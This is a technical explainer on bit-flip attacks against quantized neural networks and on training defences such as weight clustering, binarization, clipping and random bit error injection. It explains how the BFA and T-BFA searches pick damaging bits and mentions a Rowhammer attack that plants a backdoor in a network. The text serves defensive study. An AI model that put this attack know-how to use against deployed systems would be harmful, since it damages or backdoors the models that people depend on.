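# Training and fine-tuning neural networks to withstand bit flips in their weights

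## What a flipped bit does to a network, and how robustness is counted

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the answers are good. ResNet-18, an image classifier common in this literature, has about 11.7 million weights, and large language models have billions. While the network runs, computer memory stores its weights as bits. A bit flip changes one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which turns one weight into a different number. Most single flips do no visible harm, but some do a great deal. A bit-flip attack searches for the few weight bits whose flipping does the most damage and flips them.

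Hardware makers and system designers defend against flips with error-correcting memory and integrity checks. Developers can also harden a network by training it, or fine-tuning it (training a finished network a little further), so that each flip reduces its accuracy less. The practical questions are how many more flips an attacker needs against a hardened network, and whether gains measured on image classifiers carry over to large language models. Both answers depend on what a flip does to a stored weight.

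### How weights sit in memory

Training normally works with floating-point numbers. Many deployed networks then use quantization, which means storing each weight as a small integer multiplied by a shared step size. This saves memory and makes the arithmetic cheaper. For one layer of the network, with real-valued weights $w$ and $N$ bits per weight, the usual scheme is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

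The step size $\Delta$ is the gap between the real values that two neighbouring integers represent, and $q$ is the integer stored in memory. The network computes with $q\Delta$. With 8 bits the denominator is 127, so the integers run from −127 to 127, and the layer's largest weight in absolute value is stored as one of those two extremes. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which much of this field builds on, and *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* (Özdenizci and Legenstein) both use this scheme.

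Computers usually write signed integers in two's complement. If the bits are $b_{N-1}, \dots, b_0$, the integer is

$$q = -2^{N-1}\,b_{N-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{N-2} 2^i\, b_i .$$

Each bit that is 1 adds a positive power of two, except the top bit, which adds a large negative number (−128 in an 8-bit weight). A bit that is 0 adds nothing.

In a layer with 8-bit weights and a step size of 0.01, a small weight of 0.03 is stored as the integer 3, or 00000011 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125, so the network now computes with −1.25. A weight that hardly mattered now has the opposite sign and is almost as large as any in the layer (the maximum is 1.27). Flipping the lowest bit instead would have changed the weight from 0.03 to 0.02.

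The size of the jump does not depend on the weight. The other seven bits stay as they were, so the flip either brings in the −128 or takes it away:

| Stored integer | Bits before | Bits after top-bit flip | New integer | Shift in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 00000011 | 10000011 | −125 | −128 |
| 85 | 01010101 | 11010101 | −43 | −128 |
| −1 | 11111111 | 01111111 | 127 | +128 |
| −100 | 10011100 | 00011100 | 28 | +128 |

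*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example in the second row to show how one flip in the output layer can mislead a network. In general, flipping bit $i$ moves the integer by $2^i$ steps.

The size of a 128-step error depends on the step size, which in turn depends on the largest weight in the layer. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) note in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that flipping the top bit causes an error of half the quantization range, while flipping the lowest bit causes an error of one step. Suppose that nearly all the weights in a layer are below 0.1 but one is 5. The step size is then about 0.04, and a top-bit flip changes any weight in the layer by about 5, which is at least fifty times the size of nearly all the weights.

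Quantization limits how much a flip can change a weight, whereas a flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can multiply its value enormously. But this limit does not cover every number in a quantized network. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, often stay in 32-bit integers, and large language models keep their normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, in wider formats too. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) measured the expected squared change in a network's raw outputs after one random flip, using six convolutional networks, the type used in most image classifiers. The change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in the median array of biases as for a flip in the median array of 8-bit weights.

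The 8-bit arrays held 90.3% to 99.8% of all parameter bits in those networks, so random flips almost always hit bits that do little damage, but an attacker can target the parameters stored in wider formats. A defence that changes only the 8-bit weights leaves those parameters just as exposed. Stutz and colleagues quantize every parameter, including biases, so their measurements cover these parameters too.

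### How bits come to flip

Bits can flip by accident in any memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on two and a half years of errors in data-centre graphics processors, where the hardware corrected single-bit errors automatically and double-bit errors were rare. Flips also occur when designers lower a chip's supply voltage to save energy, and the error rate climbs exponentially below the minimum voltage for reliable operation. Attackers can also cause flips through Rowhammer, a weakness in which heavy use of some memory cells disturbs their neighbours. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight such flips on a discrete graphics processor. A 2026 attack from the same university, described in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, works even with error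 correction switched on.

### Thirteen chosen flips against a hundred random ones

Accidents and low voltage flip bits more or less at random, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. The 2019 paper by Rakin and colleagues showed how much more damage chosen flips do. Their search for damaging bits, which later papers call BFA, assumes the attacker knows the network's structure, weights and gradients and has a small sample of inputs, but not the training data or training settings. In their experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the sample was 256 images.

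BFA chooses one flip at a time. It runs the sample through the network and computes a gradient for every bit, which estimates how much the loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are) would change if that bit changed. In each layer, it flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the resulting loss, and restores the bit. It then keeps the flip that raised the loss most across all layers and repeats the process on the damaged network.

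The ranking has a built-in preference that follows from the two's complement formula. By the chain rule, the gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight multiplied by what the bit is worth:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i}\right| = 2^i\,\Delta\,\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right| .$$

Within one 8-bit weight, the top bit therefore always has the largest gradient, 128 times that of the lowest bit, but the attack cannot always use it. Flipping the top bit of a positive weight can only lower the weight, so if the loss rises when the weight increases, the attack has to look to another bit. The attack also makes a trial flip in each layer and measures the loss, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and is less reliable for a jump of 128 steps.

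In an 8-bit ResNet-18 with about 93 million weight bits, 13 flips (the median of five runs) were enough to cut ImageNet accuracy from 69.50% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits in the same network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

BFA's success depends at least as much on which weights it hits as on which bits it flips. One bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips will include about a dozen top-bit flips. That is roughly as many flips as BFA used in total, yet they barely affected the network.

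The damage also depends on which layer the flips hit. When Rakin and colleagues confined the attack to the first layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, 20 flips reduced accuracy on the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10 to 10.06%, compared with 84.61% when they confined the same number of flips to the last layer. They attribute this to early errors growing as they pass through later layers, but add that this explanation may be too simple for other designs, and that in ResNets the chosen flips are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

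Size gave no protection against chosen flips. ResNet-50, with more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18, failed after 11 flips. Across 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions of four smaller ResNets, there was also no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed to make the network fail.

### Two scores for a defence

The BFA experiment already provides one way to score a defence, flips to failure, which is the number of flips a given attack needs to reach a stated goal. For untargeted damage, the goal is usually chance-level accuracy, with a small margin. Rakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful when accuracy fell below 11% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and below 0.2% on ImageNet. Researchers working on defences adopted the same measure. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) reports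 that defended networks took 19.3 times as many flips to fall below 11% on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-20 architecture, and 480.1 times as many with VGG-11.

The other score is the damage done within a flip budget, the largest number of flips the attacker is allowed or can physically make. The damage is measured as robust test error, the share of test examples the network gets wrong after the bits have flipped. Clean error is its test error with no bits flipped. With a budget of up to 320 chosen flips on CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues report that their best training method held robust test error to 26.22%, while an unprotected network's was above 90%, no better than guessing.

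Writing $B$ for the stored bits, $\hat{B}$ for the bits after the attack and $D$ for the number of positions in which they differ, the attacker's problem under a budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\max_{\hat{B}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\hat{B}),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\hat{B},B) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $f(x;\hat{B})$ is the network's output on inputs $x$ and $y$ the correct answers. Stutz and colleagues add the condition that each weight may suffer at most one flip, which makes the problem easier to solve. The restriction is mild but not entirely harmless. In the thousands of simulated attacks on 8-bit networks that form the basis of *DeepNcode* (2024), a paper on protecting weights by encoding them, most attacks changed one or two bits of a weight and a few changed three or four.

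The two scores can disagree. Imagine two defences for a ten-class classifier, with invented numbers:

| Flips made by the attacker | Test error with defence A | Test error with defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 12% | 45% |
| 30 | 90% | 52% |
| 50 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |

If failure means an error of 90%, and the attack reaches it at exactly 30 flips for A and 100 for B, then B scores more than three times as high on flips to failure. At a budget of 20 flips, A is better, because it still works while B gets nearly half its answers wrong. At a budget of 50, B is better again. Both scores are correct, and they can disagree because a network that takes many flips to collapse completely may be useless long before then, while one that holds up at a small budget may fail after a few more flips. The budget should reflect how many flips an attacker can realistically make.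 Özdenizci and Legenstein point out that physical flipping takes time and can cause abnormal background activity, so the attacker has reason to keep the number small.

Both scores also depend on the attack used, so a defence that happens to hinder one particular search will look stronger than it is. BFA takes the best single flip at each step and never revises earlier choices, so a better search might find a smaller set of flips that does the same damage. The measured number of flips to failure is therefore an upper bound on the number the best possible attack would need, and the measured robust test error is a lower bound on the worst error possible within the flip budget.

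The number of flips also varies by chance. In five runs that differed only in the sample of images, BFA needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips against the same 8-bit ResNet-32. Given that spread, a doubling of the count in a single run would mean very little, but a factor of 19 would be hard to attribute to chance.

For random flips, a bit error rate replaces the budget. This rate is the probability that any given stored bit is flipped, and multiplying it by the number of bits gives the expected number of flips. For ResNet-18, a rate of 0.1% means about 93,500 flips, whereas BFA uses 13, so a result for random errors cannot be treated as a result for chosen ones.

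### Untargeted and targeted attacks

BFA is an untargeted attack, which aims only to lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the network assign a chosen wrong label to chosen inputs or classes. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) adapts BFA's search to targeted attacks by changing the loss that guides it, and distinguishes three goals. The attacker may want the network to give every input the same wrong label, to give that label to the inputs of one class regardless of what happens to the others, or to mislabel that one class while still classifying the others correctly. The third kind of attack is stealthy, meaning it leaves other inputs almost unaffected. Its loss has a second term that penalizes mistakes on the other classes.

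In their leading example, 27 flips in a ResNet-18 made it label every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose, while accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%. That is about ten points below the 2019 paper's figure for an undamaged 8-bit ResNet-18, so an operator monitoring accuracy would probably have noticed. Özdenizci and Legenstein describe an even narrower attack, which changes the answer for a single input by flipping bits only in the final layer. Such an attack might, for instance, get one person past a face recognition system.

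Overall test error is a poor measure of targeted attacks. If a benchmark has 1,000 equally common classes, an attack that ruins one of them raises the total error by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a defence scored on robust test error alone would appear to have stopped it. Evaluations of targeted attacks therefore count the flips needed to make the network give the attacker's chosen answer on the chosen inputs, and separately record how much accuracy the network loses on other inputs. A defence can help by raising either number, because an attack that needs more flips is harder to carry out and one that causes more collateral damage is easier to notice.

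### What training can change

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit two's complement weight moves it by 128 steps, however the network was trained. But training can change how the weights are distributed, and therefore how large 128 steps are relative to the other weights in the layer. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not help because, as Stutz and colleagues note, the network's decisions usually stay the same and so does the relative size of the error. The shape of the distribution has to change, for example by limiting outliers so that the network relies on many moderate weights, or by pulling a layer's weights towards a few common values.

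Developers can also prepare a network for errors by flipping bits in its quantized weights during training, either at random or by running an attack. They then update the weights to reduce the loss of both the damaged and the intact network. How well this works depends on how closely the training errors resemble the ones that come later.

Finally, training can change how the outputs depend on single weights. In an ordinary classifier, each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, so an attacker can raise the score for "cat" by altering the "cat" row, without changing the other scores. Özdenizci and Legenstein replace the separate class outputs with overlapping codes, strings of +1 and −1 in which any two classes agree in half the positions. To push an input from "dog" to "cat", the attacker must then alter several rows, and each alteration also shifts the scores of other classes.

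## Adding a penalty that groups the weights

Piecewise clustering is a training penalty that pulls each layer's positive weights towards one value and its negative weights towards another. A 2020 paper by He and colleagues introduced it alongside a stricter method, binarization-aware training, which allows each weight only two values. The paper's headline gains, withstanding 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11, probably come from binarization-aware training, and most of the evidence suggests that clustering alone achieves far less.

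### The penalty and its coefficient

The penalty is an extra term in the training loss. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, used it to harden ResNet-20 networks before attacking them, and give the term in full. Added to the ordinary loss, it makes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \Big( \big\| W_l^{+} - \mathbb{E}(W_l^{+}) \big\|_2 + \big\| W_l^{-} - \mathbb{E}(W_l^{-}) \big\|_2 \Big).$$

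$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. $W_l^{+}$ holds the positive weights of layer $l$, $W_l^{-}$ holds the negative ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean of each group. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares, so each term measures how widely a group spreads around its mean. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily this spread is weighted relative to the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

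Suppose a layer has just three positive weights, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.03, the deviations are −0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, and the penalty for the group is about $0.037\lambda$. The gradient for each weight is its deviation divided by the group's total spread, times $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{w_i - \mathbb{E}(W_l^{+})}{\big\| W_l^{+} - \mathbb{E}(W_l^{+}) \big\|_2} .$$

For the three weights, the gradients are −0.53λ, −0.27λ and +0.80λ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the two small weights and lowers the large one.

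The three gradients add up to zero, as they do for any group, because deviations from a mean always cancel. The penalty therefore does not move the mean, and the cross-entropy loss determines where each group settles. The penalty pushes small positive weights away from zero and large ones back towards it, and does the same on the negative side. The weights in an ordinary layer have a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The penalty splits this bell into two peaks with a dip at zero.

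The gradient formula also shows that the penalty never pulls a single weight harder than $\lambda$, and that the typical pull in a layer with 10,000 positive weights is only $\lambda/100$. A large weight that matters for accuracy can therefore stay far outside its peak. If a program squared the norm in the penalty, the pull would instead grow with distance, because it would be $2\lambda$ times the deviation. The value of $\lambda$ should therefore be tuned separately for each version.

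### Binarization as the limit case

In binarization-aware training, every weight in a layer is either $+c$ or $-c$, where $c$ is usually the layer's mean absolute weight, and memory holds one bit per weight for the sign. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it to update the weights. Training therefore keeps a real-valued copy of each weight. It computes the network's outputs from the binarized weights, then updates the copies as if the sign function were a straight line with a slope of one. *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System* (He, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, describes this approximation and presents clustering as a relaxation of binarization.

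If $\lambda$ were large enough to drive the penalty to zero, all positive weights in a layer would share one value and all negative weights another. The layer would then be effectively binary, although each weight would still be stored in 8 bits. With a practical $\lambda$, the weights scatter around the two peaks and can still express fine differences, which one-bit weights cannot. elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the code repository for the 2019 and 2020 papers, advises against applying the penalty to a binarized network, because its weights already take only two values.

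Storing each weight in one bit also protects a network by shrinking it in memory, a benefit that clustering lacks. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attack that uses Rowhammer to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. The attack cannot flip more bits than the number of memory pages the network occupies, and a binary network occupies so few that binarization was an effective defence. This protection may not hold against ways of flipping bits that lack this physical limit.

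### Why grouping the weights should help

According to Park and colleagues, the idea for clustering came from the observation that BFA tended to flip the top bits of small weights, turning them into very large ones, for example changing a 0 to a value with magnitude 128. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own attack. Clustering leaves fewer weights near zero, which was supposed to prevent these large shifts.

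The observation may well be correct, but it does not explain how clustering could help. Flipping the top bit shifts a weight by 128 steps whatever its starting value, and the attack also hits weights that are not close to zero. The attack logs in elliothe's repository show one top-bit flip on a weight of 21 and another on a weight of −41, which is about a third of the way to the edge of the range. The flip on the −41 weight alone cut the ImageNet accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier designed for phones, from 71.1% to 0.2%.

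The starting value of a weight also doesn't affect how much a given change alters the layer's output. A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so changing a weight by $\delta$ changes the sum by $\delta$ times the input. Attacks may hit small weights mainly because most weights are small. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies four standard deviations from zero, about two thirds of them lie within 32 steps of zero, so an attack that ignored starting values would still hit mostly those.

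Clustering can therefore help only by making those 128 steps smaller relative to the rest of the layer. Since the step size is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, the shift is almost exactly as large as that weight, and the number to watch is the shift divided by the mean absolute weight. The following layers, with invented numbers, all have the same mean:

| Layer | Mean absolute weight | Largest absolute weight | Shift from a top-bit flip | Shift ÷ mean |
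|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, 8 bits | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 5.0 |
| Two peaks, one outlier left in place, 8 bits | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 5.0 |
| Two peaks, outliers pulled in, 8 bits | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| Every weight exactly ±0.02, 8 bits | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Every weight exactly ±0.02, 1 bit | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 2.0 |

The second row directly tests the original explanation. That layer has almost no weights left near zero, but a top-bit flip damages its output as much as it does in the bell-shaped layer, because one outlier still sets the step size. The damage is smaller only in the third row, where the outliers have moved inwards.

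The last two rows differ because the weights are stored with different numbers of bits. With 8 bits, flipping the top bit of a weight at the edge of the range changes it from 127 to −1 or from −127 to 1, which leaves it close to zero. With one bit, the flip reverses the weight's sign, which is about twice as large a change. By this measure, a perfectly clustered 8-bit network should resist top-bit flips better than a binary one, but in the experiments binary networks resist better. Either real clustered networks are far from perfectly clustered, or binarization also helps in some way that the ratio does not capture. The ratio is only a guide to the direction of the effect. Errors grow and combine in later layers, so halving the shift may not double the number of flips an attacker needs.

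Weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, lowers the same ratio but spreads the weights more evenly across the range. A perfectly even spread gives a ratio of 2, compared with 1 for two tight peaks at the ends of the range. Clipping has the advantage that no weight can exceed the cap, whereas the clustering penalty only discourages outliers, and one remaining outlier is enough to undo the penalty's effect in a layer.

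### Which method produced the large gains

The abstract of the 2020 paper does not attribute its two headline factors to either method. He's dissertation treats the methods separately, comparing an ordinary 8-bit network with a binary network, a clustered 8-bit network, and two alternatives, pruning (removing weights) and adversarial training on the weights. A project poster, Yao and Fan's *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the 2020 paper only as a binarization-aware training method. Fan co-wrote that paper, so this is some evidence that binarization produced its main result.

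Park and colleagues also found that clustering increases the number of flips an attack needs. Across clustered ResNet-20 networks with several bit widths and values of $\lambda$, BFA needed an average of 38.7 flips to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%. For undefended ResNet-20 networks, it needed 30.3 flips with 8-bit weights, 24.6 with 6-bit and 16.6 with 4-bit, an average of 23.8. The clustered average is about 1.6 times the undefended average and about 1.3 times the undefended 8-bit count.

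They also used their own attack, which generates artificial images from statistics stored in the network and tries new sets until one leads to a successful attack. It needed an average of 22.4 flips against clustered networks and 11.6 against undefended ones, a factor of 1.9. These comparisons are rough because the clustered averages pool several settings, but both factors are close to 2, far below 19.

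Park and colleagues stopped each BFA run on the undefended networks at 50 flips, when 26% of the runs had not yet succeeded, and this limit could hide a larger gain. If the same limit applied to the clustered networks, their average could not have exceeded 50, which is only 2.1 times the undefended average. But a true gain of 19 times would have pushed nearly every run to the limit and the average close to 50. The average was 38.7, so many runs succeeded well before the limit. Park and colleagues' own attack had a much lower undefended average, which left more room to measure a gain, but the gain was still only a factor of about 2.

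Rakin and colleagues, who also developed BFA, obtained a similar figure with targeted attacks. They tested the stealthy version of T-BFA, which mislabels one class and leaves the others mostly intact. It needed about twice as many flips against a clustered network as against an undefended one, and about five times as many against a binary network. It still succeeded on more than 97% of the inputs it targeted, with tens of flips or fewer. The team concludes that binarization protects less well against T-BFA than against BFA, so the benefit of even the stronger defense depends on the attack.

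For ResNet-20, the factor of 19.3 almost certainly comes from binarization, and clustering alone makes an attacker use roughly twice as many flips. The factor of 480.1 for VGG-11 probably comes from binarization too, but this is less certain because the other measurements don't cover that network. The VGG-11 factor is about 25 times the ResNet-20 factor on the same benchmark, so neither is a safe estimate for another architecture.

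The clustering penalty may not even double the number of flips an attack needs. In *Don't Knock!*, training a ResNet-32 with the penalty did not protect it against the backdoor attack. But *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports that clustering raised the number of flips for every attack it tested, and raised it more than making the network twice as wide did. The paper's own attack still succeeded every time.

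### The accuracy cost and the choice of coefficient

Clustering reduces clean accuracy, probably because a network normally uses near-zero weights to ignore inputs it does not need. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.16% to 91.01%. The drop of 1.15 percentage points looks small, but it means about 15% more mistakes. Park and colleagues measured how the cost changes with $\lambda$ in ResNet-20:

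| Bits per weight | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.41% | 92.06% | 91.64% | 91.06% |
| 6 | 92.18% | 91.78% | 91.29% | 90.87% |
| 4 | 87.59% | 88.87% | 90.23% | 89.33% |

With 8 or 6 bits, accuracy falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, by about 1.3 points in total. With 4 bits, it rises at first, and at $\lambda = 0.0005$ it is 2.6 points higher than without the penalty. This would make sense if clustering shrinks the outliers. A 4-bit weight has only seven positive levels, so a few large weights make the steps so coarse that most of the others round to zero or the first level. Shrinking those large weights would make the steps finer and reduce the rounding error.

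That would indirectly support the third row of the earlier table, but the 4-bit baseline is suspect. In the same experiments, an undefended 4-bit ResNet-32 reached 92.20%, almost as good as its 8-bit version, while the 4-bit ResNet-20 lost nearly five points. Part of the improvement may come from starting with a poor network.

A developer can start from $\lambda = 0.001$, the value in elliothe's training instructions, and try smaller values if accuracy drops too much. At 0.0005 the 8-bit network lost 0.77 points of accuracy instead of 1.35. Each value requires another training run, and *The Unlikely Hero* (2024), a paper on protecting neural networks that run on optical chips, lists the heavy overhead of retraining as a common weakness of such defences. Accuracy at neighbouring values of $\lambda$ in the table differs by only 0.3 to 0.6 points at 8 and 6 bits, so it is worth repeating the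 training with different random seeds before choosing between them.

Before running any attack, the developer can compute the ratio of the largest absolute weight to the mean absolute weight in each layer. This takes seconds and shows whether the penalty has brought the outliers closer to the other weights or only moved small weights away from zero. If a higher $\lambda$ lowers accuracy and leaves the ratio unchanged, the developer has little reason to expect more protection from it.

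The networks that pass this check then need repeated attacks, with a flip limit far above the number of flips the undefended network can withstand. If the undefended network fails after 30 flips on average, attacks limited to 50 flips could not measure an improvement greater than about 1.7 times.

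## Training with random bit errors

Random bit error training flips some of the weights' bits at random at every step, whereas piecewise clustering changes the weights without flipping any bits during training. Training with random flips reduces the harm they do to image classifiers, but most of the protection usually comes from the weight clipping used with it.

### An early version for binary networks

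Hirtzlin and colleagues trained binary networks, whose weights are +1 or −1, with random bit errors. They wanted to store the weights in resistive memory, which takes up to 30 times less energy to program if the designer accepts errors in about 3.3% of the bits. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that flipping random signs during training produced networks that tolerated error rates of up to 4% without a significant loss of accuracy. But fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, adapted to the error rate used in training and became less accurate when fewer bits were wrong than in training.

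Buschjäger and colleagues blame the way the program computes the gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies its binary weights $B$ by inputs $X$, and a random mask $M$ contains −1 for each flipped weight and +1 for the rest. The layer's output is $H = (B \cdot M)X$, where the dot multiplies entry by entry. Ordinary differentiation gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = M \cdot \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H}\,X^{\top}\right).$$

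With this gradient, the mask $M$ reverses the update for every flipped weight. If $M$ is left out of the gradient instead, training still uses the outputs of the network with flipped weights, but it updates each weight as though no flip had happened.

A bit flip might turn a stored weight of +1 into −1 when a larger value would reduce the loss. If backpropagation accounts for the flip, the update lowers the stored weight, because that raises its flipped value. This helps only if the same bit is wrong again. If backpropagation ignores the flip, the update raises the stored weight, which helps if the bit is correct next time.

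The networks that Buschjäger and colleagues trained with hidden flips were more accurate under errors and did not overfit to one error rate. They trained at bit error rates from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Training at higher error rates still lowered accuracy somewhat when few bits were wrong. They did not train networks with visible flips for comparison, so their explanation for the earlier overfitting is plausible but not directly tested.

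They also tried to get the same protection without flipping bits during training. A neuron in a binary network adds up terms of +1 and −1, and its output depends on which side of a threshold the sum falls. Each flip changes the sum by 2, so if the sum is 10 and the threshold is zero, the output survives any four flips, but a fifth can change it. Penalizing neurons with small margins, meaning sums close to the threshold, increased the margins but lowered accuracy at every error rate. One likely reason is that a network can classify an image correctly even when some of its neurons change their outputs. The penalty doesn't account for this, whereas training with bit flips does, because it measures the loss on the final classification.

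### The training step

Stutz and colleagues apply the method to weights with several bits. They minimize the expected sum of two losses,

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\tilde{w}),y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x;w),y)\big],$$

where $w$ stands for the intact weights and $\tilde{w}$ for the same weights after random flips. Each training step works on one batch of examples:

1. Clip every floating-point weight to the range from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$.
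2. Quantize the weights to integers, and convert the integers back to real values for the calculations.
3. Run the batch through the intact network and compute the gradient.
4. Flip each bit of the integers with probability $p$, and convert the damaged integers to real values.
5. Run the same batch through the damaged network and compute a second gradient.
6. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the floating-point weights from step 1.

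The program then discards the damaged weights and draws new flips for the next batch, so damage never accumulates. It keeps a floating-point copy of the weights because most updates are much smaller than one quantization step and would be lost if the program rounded the weights after each update.

Step 6 applies the second gradient to the undamaged weights without reversing any signs, as in the binary method with hidden flips. This is a natural choice for 8-bit weights because a top-bit flip shifts a weight by 128 steps, so slightly raising the stored weight also slightly raises its damaged version.

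Stutz and colleagues describe step 6 as averaging the gradients, but their pseudocode adds them. The sum is twice the average, so adding has the same effect as averaging and doubling the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each update. A developer who builds this method into an existing training program may need to adjust the learning rate.

The number of flips is far larger than in any attack described so far. SimpleNet, the convolutional network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 5.5 million weights. With 8 bits per weight and a bit error rate of 2%, the expected number of flips per step is

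$$5.5\ \text{million} \times 8 \times 0.02 = 880{,}000 .$$

About 110,000 of these flips hit top bits, and about 15% of all weights have at least one bit flipped. Training on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 98,000 steps (250 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128). Over that time, each weight's top bit flips nearly 2,000 times, so the network can't depend on any single weight being correct.

### Choosing the settings

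Stutz and colleagues train on the loss from clean weights as well as the loss from weights with flipped bits, because including the clean loss prevents a rise in clean error and makes training more stable. They start without flips, since injecting them from the beginning can stop the network from converging. On CIFAR-10, they introduce flips once the clean loss falls below 1.75.

The loss threshold for starting bit flips has to change with the number of classes. A network that assigns equal probability to $K$ classes has a loss of $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 4.61 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The thresholds of 1.75 and 3.5 for these datasets are both about 76% of $\ln K$, so flips begin once the network has clearly learned something. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the threshold of 6 is higher than $\ln K$, which is 5.30, so flips could begin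 almost immediately. For a new dataset, three quarters of $\ln K$ is a reasonable first setting.

The bit error rate $p$ should match the highest rate the network is likely to face. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an earlier paper on the same method, tested many combinations. The following results are for 8-bit SimpleNets on CIFAR-10 with $w_{\max} = 0.1$. The first column gives the rate used in training, and the others give test error at different rates:

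| Training rate | No flips | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clipping only) | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% | 17.80% | 27.02% |
| 0.1% | 4.72% | 6.74% | 8.53% | 11.40% | 15.97% | 23.59% |
| 1% | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% | 12.25% | 27.21% |
| 1.5% | 5.53% | 6.84% | 7.76% | 8.80% | 10.03% | 11.68% |
| 2% | 5.71% | 7.00% | 7.83% | 8.69% | 9.70% | 10.91% |

Training with a bit error rate of 0.1% barely helps. Training at 1% works well for test rates up to 1.5%, but at 2.5% the network does no better than one trained with clipping alone. Training at 2% prevents that collapse and adds about 0.9 percentage points to clean error. If the future rate is uncertain, training at too high a rate is safer than training at too low a rate, because the extra clean error is small compared with the increase in error at rates well above the training rate.

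Gradually raising the bit error rate during training did not help. In a separate comparison at a 1% bit error rate, Stutz and colleagues measured a robust test error of 7.60% with the ordinary method and 7.98% when the rate rose slowly over the first half of training.

Clipping matters more than any of these refinements. Random flips during training tend to produce a few outlier weights, which enlarge the shift from every top-bit flip. With $w_{\max} = 1$, which probably restricts few weights, training at a 1% bit error rate gave a clean error of 7.38% and a robust test error of 21.08% at a 1.5% bit error rate. Clipping at 0.1 without injecting flips gave lower errors of 4.82% and 12.22%, respectively.

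Normalization layers also affect robustness to bit errors. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales signals with averages collected during training. Those averages may no longer fit once flips have changed the signals. In an unclipped SimpleNet trained without flips, robust test error at a bit error rate of 0.5% was 52.52% with batch normalization and 11.28% with group normalization, which computes fresh averages for each input. Stutz and colleagues therefore use group normalization, although it raised the clean error of ResNet-50 from 3.67% to 6.81%. Recomputing the batch averages at test time reduced SimpleNet's robust error with batch normalization to 9.63%, but this requires the network to process inputs in batches.

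### What injection adds to clipping

On SimpleNet with $w_{\max} = 0.1$, injecting bit flips at a 1% rate during training lowered robust test error at a 1.5% bit error rate from 12.22% to 8.65%. Using a separate weight limit for each layer lowered it further, to 7.02%. The per-layer limits account for much of that last improvement, because test error with them was 8.14% even without injected flips.

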